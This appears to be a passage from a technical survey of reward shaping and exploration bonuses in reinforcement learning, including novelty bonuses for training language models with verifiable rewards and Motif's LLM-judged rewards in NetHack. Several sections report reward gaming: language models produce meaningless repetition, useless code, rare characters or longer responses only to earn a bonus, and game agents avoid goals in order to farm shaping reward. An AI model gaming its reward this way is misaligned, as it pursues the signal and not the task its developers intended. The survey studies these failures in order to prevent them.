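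The equivalence also explains why a poor potential can slow the agent down. Such a potential acts like wrong initial beliefs that the agent has to unlearn, and the theorem puts no limit on how long that takes. Shaping is still useful because, as *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) points out, a designer cannot easily write initial beliefs into a neural network.

### The potential at the end of an episode

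If an episode stops after N steps, the term γ^N·Φ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Suppose the agent can choose between two exits, with γ = 0.99. The first gives a task reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while the second gives no task reward but has a potential of 2. Apart from −Φ(s), which is the same for both, the first exit is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.99·2 = 1.98, so the agent learns to take the wrong exit.

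Grzes solved this in 2017 by setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends, wherever the agent is. The second exit is then worth 0 and the first is still worth 1. In effect, the last step subtracts any potential the agent has built up during the episode.

### Why novelty and curiosity bonuses do not fit

The theorem requires a fixed potential for each state. Novelty and curiosity bonuses depend on the agent's history and change during training, so the same move can earn 0.5 early in training and 0.05 later. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. But a count bonus is still not a difference between potentials, because it is positive on every visit and an agent always gains reward by moving in a loop.

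In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert other shaping rewards into potential-based ones. Behboudian and colleagues later proved that the conversion could change the best policy after the first action. Their replacement, PIES, reduces the weight of the shaping reward to zero during training, like the decay schedules described earlier.

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, allowed the potential to depend on anything, including the agent's whole training history. In an episodic task that ends at step N, the discounted shaping rewards from step t onwards add up to γ^(N−t)·Φ_N − Φ_t, where Φ_t is the potential at step t. The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this sum does not depend on the agent's action at step t. Both terms may depend on that action, as long as the effects cancel.

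### Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation

Their method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), treats each bonus as a loan. The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last step of the episode. There it receives no bonus and instead repays all the earlier ones with interest:

F′_last = −Σ F_n/γ^(N−1−n)

The sum runs over all steps before the last. In an episode of three steps with γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.3 and 0.2, the agent loses 0.3/0.81 + 0.2/0.9, or about 0.593, at the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, this loss is 0.48, the same as the discounted total of the two bonuses.

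At any later step, the bonuses and deductions still to come add up to a total fixed by the earlier bonuses that have not yet been deducted. The agent's next action cannot change that total, so the bonuses and deductions do not affect which action is best. This argument assumes that a bonus does not depend on what the agent does later in the episode. Count-based bonuses, RND and ICM meet this condition, but most versions of empowerment do not, because they reward a state for what the agent could do from there.

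An agent that accounted for the penalty that cancels its bonuses at the end of an episode would ignore the bonuses completely. PBIM helps only because the agent takes time to learn about this delayed penalty, and meanwhile the bonuses guide its exploration. But since most bonuses are positive and the penalty is large, the agent may first learn that the end of an episode is bad, even though the goal is often there. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a normalised version, which subtracts the average bonus from each bonus so that both the bonuses and the penalty are zero on average.

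Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from the longer of the two 2024 papers, lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. The designer can spread the subtraction over several steps, as long as the amounts add up to the full bonus and none is subtracted before the agent receives it. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based shaping reward that preserves the best policies under their condition. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRM still applies only to episodic tasks.

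In the version they tested, GRM subtracts each bonus, adjusted for discounting, from the agent's reward D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0, the bonus cancels out immediately, and if D is as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM. With D = 1, the agent receives F_t − F_(t−1)/γ on most steps, so it gains by moving to a place with a higher bonus but not by staying there.

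### DoorKey and Cliff Walking

Forbes and colleagues tested the conversions in the 8-by-8 DoorKey. The bonus was β/n, where n was the number of times the agent had been on the same square in the current episode, counted separately with and without the key. The best policy reaches the goal as quickly as possible, so shorter episodes indicate a better policy. Episodes were cut off after 640 steps.

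They chose settings in which they expected the bonus to do different amounts of harm. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, a second visit to a square earned 0.0025, and a one-step delay near the goal reduced the return by about 0.01, so waiting gave no net gain. With β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the second visit earned 0.01 and the delay reduced the return by at most 0.005.

The table gives the average number of steps each trained agent needed to reach the goal. The last column gives the number of training steps before convergence in the setting with the largest bonus.

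| Method | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training steps, β = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | did not learn | did not learn | – |
| Unconverted bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| PBIM | 37.1 | did not learn | did not learn | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
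| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | did not learn | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

A dash means that the agent never converged.

Where the bonus rewarded waiting, the agent with the unconverted bonus took about 25 more steps than the best agents. GRM with D = 10 removed almost all of this excess in both versions and also learned much faster. PBIM removed less of it and needed normalisation to learn at all. GRM with D = 1 and no normalisation failed in one setting. Forbes and colleagues' explanation is that in a region where the bonus stays at F, each step earns F − F/γ, which is slightly negative, so the agent learns to avoid regions where the bonus is high.

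These results seem to come from one training run per method and setting, with 16 copies of the game in parallel. The reported significance tests therefore give little information about how much the results would vary between runs.

An experiment in the Cliff Walking environment tested whether the conversions prevent a useless bonus from distracting the agent. The agent crosses a grid along the edge of a cliff. It receives 100 for reaching the goal, −100 for falling and −1 for any other step, so the best route takes 13 steps and earns 88 in total. A table-based agent without a bonus found this route in about 500 episodes. With the RND bonus, it needed about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards.

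The normalised conversions learned about as fast as the agent without a bonus. In final tests over ten runs per method, only the agent without a bonus and the two versions of GRM with D = 1 took the best route every time. The other methods had the same theoretical guarantee but had not fully reached the optimum after 5,000 episodes. In a longer version of the grid, where Forbes and colleagues expected the bonus to be necessary, the agent without one again finished among the best.

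### Failure in long episodes

A year later, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that their own conversions failed in Montezuma's Revenge with RND as the bonus. PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation, because the agent almost immediately learned to stand still.

The cause was the size of the penalty that cancels the bonuses at the end of an episode. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99, the penalty for a bonus from the first step must be 1/0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁹, times as large as the bonus. Forbes and colleagues found penalties of about this size in the training data. In DoorKey, the factor is at most about 620 with the same γ. The guarantee holds in both games, but no neural network can learn usefully from rewards that range from less than 1 to 10¹⁹.

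GRM avoids such penalties by subtracting the agent's bonuses sooner. A delay of one step worked best in preliminary tests, but both versions of GRM still scored significantly lower than unconverted RND. PIES did well at first, then declined as its bonus approached zero halfway through training. Its final score was also lower than RND's, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059).

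The proposed repair, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only when it would change which actions are best. It uses separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus, as RND does. Let Q_task(s,a) be the estimated task return after action a, and V_task(s) and V_intrinsic(s) the returns that the agent expects from its current policy. ADOPS computes

C = V_task(s) − Q_task(s,a) + V_intrinsic(s) − γV_intrinsic(s′) − F

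Adding C to the bonus F would make the action exactly as valuable as the current policy when both rewards are counted. If the action is worse than the current policy by task reward alone, ADOPS adds min(0, C − ε), where ε is a tiny constant, so the action stays worse overall. Otherwise it adds max(0, C), so the action stays at least as good.

In the earlier loop example, the agent expects a task return of 0.90 from walking straight to the goal, and one more step in the loop would lower that return by 0.009. The loop gives a bonus of 0.05, and the walk gives none. C is therefore 0.009 − 0.05 = −0.041, and ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.009, so it no longer makes up for the return lost to the delay.

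Unlike PBIM and GRM, ADOPS allows the total bonus to depend on the agent's actions. For example, a bonus equal to the task reward is harmless, since doubling every reward leaves the best policy the same. GRM would cancel this bonus, but ADOPS in its ideal form would leave it unchanged. ADOPS also works in tasks without episodes.

The proof assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that does not settle on a policy that changing a single action would clearly improve. Early in training, the estimates are poor. Before the first task reward, they should all be about zero. According to its formula, ADOPS then raises the bonus of any action that is expected to bring less novelty than usual, so the bonus guides exploration less well. A variant called ADOPES starts without the correction and phases it in during training.

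Forbes and colleagues ran RND, PIES and each version of ADOPS 20 times. All the ADOPS versions had higher average scores than RND, but only ADOPES was significantly better (p = 0.038). The evidence is modest because it comes from one game and one of many comparisons. Still, ADOPES is the only method here that kept a guarantee and beat the unconverted bonus in a game that requires long exploration.

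### A bonus as an estimate of the value of information

Lidayan and colleagues also object that PBIM cancels every bonus at the end of an episode. This treats what the agent has learned as worthless from then on, even though the agent can use it in the next episode.

Their alternative starts from a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), a model in which the agent's state includes everything it has observed so far. Let h be that history and h₀ the history at the start, when the agent knows only which worlds are likely. They split the value of being in state s with history h into two parts:

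V(s,h) = [V(s,h) − V(s,h₀)] + V(s,h₀)

The bracketed expression is the value of information, the extra return an ideal agent could earn because of what it has observed. The last term is the value of opportunity, or how good the place would be if the agent had learned nothing. Searching an empty part of a maze has value as information because it leaves less to search, but watching random pictures on a television has none, however badly the agent predicts them. Lidayan and colleagues therefore regard a bonus as a signal of one or both values, and the noisy-TV problem as a case where the signal is wrong.

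They then define a potential φ on the agent's history instead of its current state:

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

For an ordinary learning agent, they prove that if φ never decreases and has an upper limit, the best policy under the combined reward eventually becomes arbitrarily close to the best policy for the task. This is because such a potential must eventually level off, and then it cannot give any policy a noticeable advantage.

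The first experiment had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had pulled. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and it still learned to pull the rewarded one every time. With a bonus for varied behaviour instead, it alternated between the rewarded lever and others.

The hill-climbing task Mountain Car was a harder test. The car first has to drive up the opposite slope, and each step costs 1 until it reaches the goal or 200 steps have passed. Lidayan and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three added rewards:

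- A direct reward for distance from the bottom of the valley made the agent avoid the goal, because it could collect more reward by staying on the slopes.
- Classic potential-based shaping with the same distance as the potential preserved the best policy but did not help the agent learn. They suggest that the penalty for rolling back may have cancelled the encouragement to climb.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training, smoothed over time, helped the agent reach the goal sooner. Rolling back did not lower it.

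They also prove a result for meta-learning, in which an outer algorithm trains an agent to learn well across many tasks. Shaping with a potential that depends on the history never changes which learning strategy is best, and no other form of added reward can guarantee this for every problem. In a test, the agent had ten pulls on two slot machines, one that paid out 10% of the time and one that paid out 90% of the time. When the potential was the number of pulls on whichever machine paid out first, the outer algorithm found a good strategy sooner. When that number was used directly as a reward, the resulting agent stuck with the first machine to pay out, even if it was the one with the 10% rate.

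Prediction error can rise and fall, so it does not directly fit the theorem for ordinary learning agents. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting a curiosity bonus into two parts. The first uses a fixed model's error at each state as a classic potential. The second uses the learning model's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples as a potential on the history. An agent cannot keep raising that accuracy forever by watching a noisy television. The designer has to work out such a conversion by hand for each bonus, and Lidayan and colleagues' experiments cover only small problems, none of which requires as much exploration as Montezuma's Revenge.

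## Exploration bonuses in training language models

Researchers also use exploration bonuses when the agent in training is itself a language model. As Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, the state is then the prompt plus the text written so far. An action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. The environment adds no randomness, because each new state is just the old text plus the chosen token.

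In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answer, for example by comparing the result of a maths problem with the known solution. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several solutions to the same problem. The checker gives each solution i a reward R_i, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for each solution:

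A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of a solution more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If two of eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58.

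### Hard problems and uniform answers

If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is common on hard problems. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will fail all eight attempts about 92% of the time. The reward is sparse in the same way as in the corridor with 20 junctions, although a language model starts with far more knowledge than an agent that acts at random.

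GRPO also gives two correct solutions the same advantage even if one repeats a familiar method and the other uses a new one. Suppose a group contains some wrong solutions and eleven correct ones, ten using algebra and one using geometry. Training reinforces algebra ten times and geometry once. Geometry may then become so rare that the model stops producing it.

Two measures separate these effects. Accuracy on one attempt is the average share of attempts that are right. Coverage, usually called pass@k, is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that always solves five of ten problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model that solves each of the ten problems 20% of the time has 20% accuracy but 97% coverage over 16 attempts. Coverage matters for training because RLVR can reinforce only solutions that the model produces.

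On six sets of maths problems, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Count Counts* that extending GRPO training from 120 to 260 steps raised average accuracy from 40.5% to 41.0% but lowered average coverage from about 65% to 61.6%.

### IMAGINE: the novelty of a whole response

*Navigate the Unknown* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapts random network distillation (RND) to language models. Its method, IMAGINE, uses a small frozen target network and a small predictor. Both take a problem and its response as input, and the predictor's error measures how novel the response is.

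Treating every partial response as a state would be closer to the original RND, but Gao and colleagues found that it was slow and severely reduced performance. Five responses of 253, 416, 515, 549 and 701 tokens, for example, contain 2,434 partial responses. All five provide partial responses of up to 253 tokens, but only one provides any longer than 549. The predictor is trained on few long examples, so its error on long text stays high and the model can increase its reward by writing longer responses. IMAGINE instead gives the networks only the complete responses, five in this example.

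It then converts the errors into a bonus:

1. It rescales the errors within each batch so that the least novel response gets 0 and the most novel gets 0.5.
2. It sets the bonus of every right response to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining bonuses by 40/(40 + n). If n is the number of training steps, as seems likely, the bonus halves by step 40 and falls to about 14% by step 250.
4. It adds the bonus to the advantage that GRPO has already computed.

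Adding the bonus to the reward instead would make GRPO subtract the group's average bonus, so a response could become less probable merely because others in its group were more novel.

With these settings, the novelty bonus cannot outweigh the penalty for a wrong answer when the group contains a right one. If one of five responses is right, each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5, which the largest bonus only raises to zero. If all five are wrong and earn the same reward, their advantages are zero before the bonus and mostly positive after it. The model then learns to make its more unusual mistakes more often, which helps only if they are closer to a solution than its usual ones.

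Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on school maths problems (GSM8K) and on Countdown, where the model has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers. They report average accuracy over five runs.

| Task | PPO | PPO with IMAGINE | GRPO | GRPO with IMAGINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.5% | 81.7% | 80.8% | 82.5% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 55.3% | 59.2% | 67.1% | 71.3% |
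| Countdown, four numbers | 33.1% | 38.1% | 38.7% | 47.4% |

The gains were largest on the hardest task, where the task reward is sparsest. But results also varied most on that task, with standard deviations of 4.5 points for GRPO alone and 5.7 with IMAGINE. DAPO, a 2025 refinement of GRPO, reached 46.9% on the same task without a bonus and 49.2% with IMAGINE. Switching from GRPO to DAPO therefore helped almost as much as adding the bonus.

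The evidence for the individual design choices is weaker. On the easier version of Countdown, the whole-response bonus alone raised GRPO's accuracy to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong answers raised it to 70.7%, and adding the bonus after computing the advantage raised it to 71.3%. Each of these steps is no larger than about one standard deviation between runs.

Gao and colleagues report a relative improvement of 22% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the number solved on a single attempt rose from 9 to 11. With 32 attempts per problem, the number solved at least once rose from 10 to 12. Each model solved only one more problem with the 31 extra attempts, so this test shows higher accuracy but no sign that IMAGINE made the attempts more varied.

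### Count Counts: estimating visits by flipping coins

MERCI, a method from Zhang and colleagues, estimates how often the model has reached a similar partial solution. It adds a small network, f, on top of a second copy of the language model. For every partial solution the model writes, MERCI draws 20 random numbers, each 1 or −1, and trains f to predict them.

The numbers are random, so the best prediction for a partial solution that has occurred n times is the average of its n lists. After one visit, each average is 1 or −1, and its square is 1. After two visits, the average is 1, 0 or −1, and its square is ½ on average. In general the expected square is 1/n, so

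(1/20)·‖f(s)‖² ≈ 1/N(s)

where N(s) is the estimated count. Using 20 numbers instead of one makes the estimate less noisy. Because f is a neural network, a new partial solution that resembles familiar ones also gets a high count.

MERCI treats 1/N(s) as the variance of its estimate of the reward at s. In a game, the agent may also be uncertain about where an action will lead, but appending a token has only one possible result. MERCI can therefore add the variances along a response and take the square root of the sum. If each of 100 steps has a variance of 1, the total uncertainty is √100 = 10. Adding the standard deviations instead would give 100 and exaggerate the uncertainty of long responses. In practice, MERCI also divides the sum by the length of the response before taking the root.

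### How the model chases the bonus

A count bonus rewards any unusual text, whether or not it helps solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues describe meaningless repetition, blocks of code and rare characters that the model produced only because they earned the bonus. The model had no tool to run code in their maths task, so the code blocks were of no use.

They use three filters to limit this. The first keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each response (the top 30% in maths and 20% in database queries). The second keeps runs of neighbouring tokens with high bonuses and discards isolated ones. The third removes the bonus from repetition, code blocks and other content the designers consider irrelevant.

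Without the third filter, MERCI's average accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 40.5% for GRPO without any bonus and 42.2% for the full method. Its coverage also fell below GRPO's. MERCI therefore depends on people deciding in advance which kinds of novelty are useless, and Zhang and colleagues note that this filter can differ from task to task.

After filtering, MERCI compares the bonuses within a group. It subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation and sets negative results to zero. It then multiplies this value, E, by a weight γ and adds it to the advantage A, up to a cap:

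- If A is positive or zero, the new advantage is min(A + γE, 1.5A).
- If A is negative, the new advantage is min(A + γE, 0.5A).

In the group with two right solutions out of eight, a right solution's advantage can rise from 1.73 to at most 2.60, and a wrong solution's from −0.58 to at most −0.29. Novelty can therefore increase the reward for a right solution or reduce the penalty for a wrong one, but it cannot turn a penalty into a reward. The weight γ rises during the first 10 training steps, then decays to a tenth of its maximum by step 200.

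This cap makes MERCI less useful on the hardest problems. If every solution in a group is wrong and receives the same reward, A is zero, so the cap is zero and MERCI adds nothing. MERCI therefore helps the model learn from groups that already contain a success. IMAGINE gives most of its bonuses when a group contains none, so it also encourages the model to search in those cases.

### Accuracy and coverage with MERCI

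Zhang and colleagues trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged the results over six problem sets. They measured coverage with 256 attempts per problem on the two AIME sets and 8 or 16 on the others.

| Training | Accuracy on one attempt | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 40.5% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, longer training | 41.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with MERCI | 42.2% | 67.4% |
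| DAPO | 42.2% | 66.9% |
| DAPO with MERCI | 44.9% | 69.0% |

The original table lists GRPO's coverage as 65.8%, but the six results beside it average 65.2%. MERCI raised accuracy on every set with both algorithms. Coverage improved less consistently, and the gains came largely from AIME. With GRPO, MERCI raised the number of problems solved from 15 to 18 of the 30 from 2025 and from 23 to 24 for 2024, while coverage fell slightly on three of the other four sets. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

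In another test of the MERCI exploration bonus, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to write database queries and tested on Spider, a collection of queries it had not trained on. GRPO alone raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.7%, but coverage, the share of queries solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell from 94.6% to 82.9%. Adding MERCI raised accuracy to 78.0% and coverage to 85.6%, which recovered less than a quarter of the coverage lost.

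### Surprise, rare answers and different approaches

A language model's own probabilities provide a cheaper signal. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, give a larger bonus to responses that the model itself considered improbable. For a response of T tokens, the bonus B is the average surprisal per token:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log(probability of each token)

Dai and colleagues had tried counts first. They turned each response into a list of numbers meant to capture its meaning and sorted these lists into cells. Most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells, so the counts hardly distinguished one line of reasoning from another.

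Surprise has a different weakness. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can raise such a bonus by writing incoherent text. CDE therefore caps the bonus at a fraction of the size of the task reward:

r = r_task + ω·min(|r_task|/κ, αB)

Here ω is a weight that usually falls during training, κ sets the cap and α scales the surprise. With ω = 1, κ = 4 and a task reward of −1 for a wrong answer, the total reward for that answer is at most −0.75. The bonus favours unusual right answers and leaves the largest penalty on the wrong answers that the model wrote with the most confidence.

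The cap is less effective when GRPO computes advantages from these combined rewards. If all the answers in a group are wrong, their rewards differ only by the bonus. GRPO then divides these small differences by their standard deviation, which magnifies them, and the most surprising wrong answers get a positive advantage.

CDE has a second bonus for algorithms such as PPO that also learn a value estimate. For this bonus, CDE trains several value estimates on different samples of the data and rewards the model where the estimates disagree. Dai and colleagues prove that in a simplified class of environments this disagreement approximates a count bonus. They report a gain of about three points on AIME over standard training.

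Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, avoid the difficulty of comparing reasoning by counting only final answers. If the model has given answer a to problem x N times, the bonus is

min(1, 1/√N(x,a))

The model could exploit this bonus by reasoning as before and writing a different number at the end. To prevent that, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it. But the method cannot reward new reasoning that reaches a familiar answer, because all reasoning that ends in the same answer shares one count. When a problem has only one right answer, any other answer that earns the bonus is wrong.

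In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), Li and colleagues use a trained model to judge how different responses are. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) describes their signal as a semantic diversity score from a separate model. For maths, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide whether two solutions use the same approach. Rewording a proof should not change the classifier's decision, but the bonus is only as reliable as those decisions.

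These signals are hard to rank. Yang and colleagues found no study that compares the main methods, including IMAGINE, MERCI and CDE, on a shared benchmark.

### An independent test and a separate explorer

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added an RND bonus to DAPO and compared it with DAPO alone on three small models. Their RND networks take the language model's internal activations as input instead of its text. They applied the bonus only to correct answers. When they applied it to all answers instead, training became unstable because the model could increase its reward with what they call "novel garbage".

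The table gives average accuracy and coverage, in per cent, over 64 attempts on five sets of maths problems. ExpDis is the method Punjwani and Goldblum propose instead.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B coverage | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Qwen3-4B coverage | Ministral-3-3B accuracy | Ministral-3-3B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 73.8 | 61.1 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 56.5 |
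| DAPO | 45.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 81.1 | 29.6 | 60.1 |
| DAPO with bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 80.8 | 29.2 | 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 82.8 | 30.9 | 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 84.5 | 32.2 | 64.6 |
| ExpDis, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 | 66.5 | 87.6 | 34.8 | 72.6 |

The bonus slightly lowered both measures on all three models, although the responses became more varied. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B gave an average of 9.4 different final answers per problem, compared with 8.5 after DAPO alone. This variety did not lead to more solved problems. Punjwani and Goldblum also tried bonus weights from 0.25 to 2 with three training runs and again found lower average performance than with DAPO alone.

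The bonus also damaged abilities that the maths reward does not measure. On tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, the model trained with the bonus did modestly worse than it had before this training. Punjwani and Goldblum note that a model could forget most of Wikipedia and still earn a high reward for maths. A game-playing agent that starts from random weights does not have this problem, because it has no prior knowledge to lose.

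This is good evidence against adding an RND bonus directly to DAPO, but it does not replicate either earlier method, because IMAGINE gives its bonus only to wrong answers and MERCI uses counts, filters and a different cap. Punjwani and Goldblum were also promoting a rival method. Their results still conflict with Gao and colleagues' view that giving the bonus to right answers causes instability and that it should go to wrong ones instead.

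ExpDis uses a separate explorer so that the final model never learns from the bonus:

1. A copy of the model, the explorer, trains with the task reward and the novelty bonus.
2. A filter keeps only its right solutions that finish within the length limit and contain no repetitive loops. It then selects the shortest one for each problem, up to 500 in total.
3. The original model, now called the student, learns to imitate these solutions.
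4. The student trains with DAPO on the task reward alone.

The process can then start again from the improved student. In the multi-round version, the bonus weight falls from 0.75 to 0.25 over four rounds.

One round of ExpDis outperformed DAPO even when DAPO trained for four times as many steps. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.8% with the full method and 50.1% with DAPO. The filter and the final training stage both mattered, as the score fell to 49.8% without either. Replacing RND with two other novelty bonuses lowered average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so the choice of bonus seems less important than keeping it out of the student's training. But the published ablation tables do not include an explorer trained without a bonus, so filtering and imitation may account for part of the gain.

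Punjwani and Goldblum used Li and colleagues' classifier to count different approaches. For Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2024, the number of approaches divided by the number of attempts was 0.100 before training, 0.096 after DAPO, 0.091 after longer DAPO training and 0.143 with the full version of ExpDis. In 64 attempts, these ratios would correspond to about six approaches with DAPO and nine with ExpDis. With longer DAPO training, coverage rose while the number of approaches fell, so a model can solve more problems without using more approaches.

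*Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) makes the broader objection that intrinsic rewards for language models don't adequately account for which exploration is useful. Its method, HeRL, instead gives the model a description of the behaviour that earns the task reward, and adds a bonus for responses with more potential for improvement. Unlike a novelty bonus, this approach needs a reward whose requirements can be put into words.

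## Motif: reward from an LLM's preferences between events

If an agent has met two events equally often, a count bonus gives the same reward for both, even when one is finding a hidden door and the other is walking into a wall. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to distinguish such events in NetHack. The LLM compares pairs of messages from the game and picks the more promising one. A small network, the reward model, learns to give each message a score that fits these choices. An agent then trains on the scores, alone or together with the task reward. A plain-language summary, also titled *Motif*, from the Montreal research institute Mila describes the reward as a measure of how desirable a game situation is.

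Motif never has the LLM play, and relies on the idea that judging an event is easier than choosing the actions that lead to it. Klissarov and colleagues also let an LLM choose the actions, and it made no progress, although they acknowledge that much more work on the prompts might have helped. A later paper, *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024), reports a result that may explain this failure. An LLM asked to write out the next observation in NetHack had an accuracy of 0%. An LLM that cannot predict the result of an action may still have learned from its training text that hidden doors are worth finding.

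### How the LLM compares messages

The messages came from ten training runs of a standard NetHack agent that learned from the in-game score. Klissarov and colleagues recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, up to a billion, so the collection includes both weak and stronger play. It contains about 10 million observations but no actions or rewards. They drew 500,000 random pairs of observations from it.

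The annotator was the chat version of Llama 2 70B, an LLM from Meta with 70 billion parameters. For each pair, the LLM was prompted to describe its knowledge of NetHack and the game's goal, analyse both messages, and name the first, the second or neither as more likely to bring progress. The prompt also included one sentence of advice to favour agents that raise the score, such as by killing monsters, collecting gold and descending stairs.

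In one comparison, Llama 2 was given a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet, and another about solid stone. It chose the first because a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and the helmet might help in fights. The choice was sensible, but the first reason was wrong because the staircase led up. When the LLM compared an empty message with the one about solid stone, it chose neither. Allowing that answer reduces the noise from forced guesses.

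In the notes to their code, Klissarov and colleagues estimate that Llama 2 70B needs about 72 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to compare 100,000 pairs, or about 360 GPU-hours for all 500,000. The agent trains for 2 billion steps, and at the same rate, one comparison per step would take more than 160 years of GPU time. The reward model is small enough to run on every step, so the LLM only has to compare the 500,000 pairs once.

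### From choices to scores

The reward model reads a message character by character and gives it a score r. For two messages a and b, the scores determine the probability that the LLM prefers a:

P(a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))]

Here exp(x) means e raised to the power x. Suppose a message about a hidden door has a score of 1.2 and one about solid stone has a score of 0.2. Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.2) is about 1.22, so the model predicts that the LLM will prefer the hidden door with probability 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22), or 73%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

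Training adjusts the network to make the LLM's choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the LLM's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the LLM chose the hidden door and 1.31 if it chose the stone, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If the LLM chose neither, the loss is the average of the two, 0.81. This average is lowest, at 0.69, when the two messages have equal scores, so these answers pull the scores together.

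A difference in scores reflects how consistently the LLM prefers one kind of message, not necessarily how much more useful the event is. If the LLM always preferred finding five gold pieces to finding two, training would keep pushing the scores apart, even though three extra gold pieces hardly matter.

Because the network takes text as input, it can also score messages that were not in the 500,000 pairs. If it has learned to give high scores to messages about killing newts and grid bugs, it will probably give a high score to a similar message about another monster.

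### From scores to a reward

Adding 100 to every score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged, so the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Klissarov and colleagues therefore need a common scale before they can use the scores as rewards. They subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, and then compute the reward for a message m as

r_intrinsic(m) = r(m)/N_ep(m)³ if r(m) ≥ ε, and 0 otherwise

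The threshold ε is the median score, and N_ep(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode.

The threshold removes the lower half of the scores, where Klissarov and colleagues expected the LLM's imperfect judgements to add noise. It also removes information about what to avoid. Messages about kicking a kitten or collapsing under a heavy load received some of the lowest scores, but the agent earns zero for them rather than a penalty, just as it does for dull events in the lower half.

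Dividing by the cube of the count leaves little reward for repetition. A message with a score of 1.2 gives the agent a reward of 1.2 the first time, 0.15 the second time and about 0.04 the third. Even with endless repetition, the total would never exceed about 1.44. If the score were divided by the square root of the count, as in the classical novelty bonus, the total would grow without limit.

The count restarts in each episode, so opening a door earns as much reward in the millionth game as in the first. The reward also isn't a difference between potentials, so the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply.

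The agent learns from a weighted sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward. When the task is to maximise the in-game score, both weights are 0.1, so β = 1. In the tasks with sparse rewards, the task reward has a weight of 10 and the intrinsic reward keeps its weight of 0.1, so β = 0.01. The task reward needs the larger weight in these tasks so that the agent still pursues it despite rarely receiving it.

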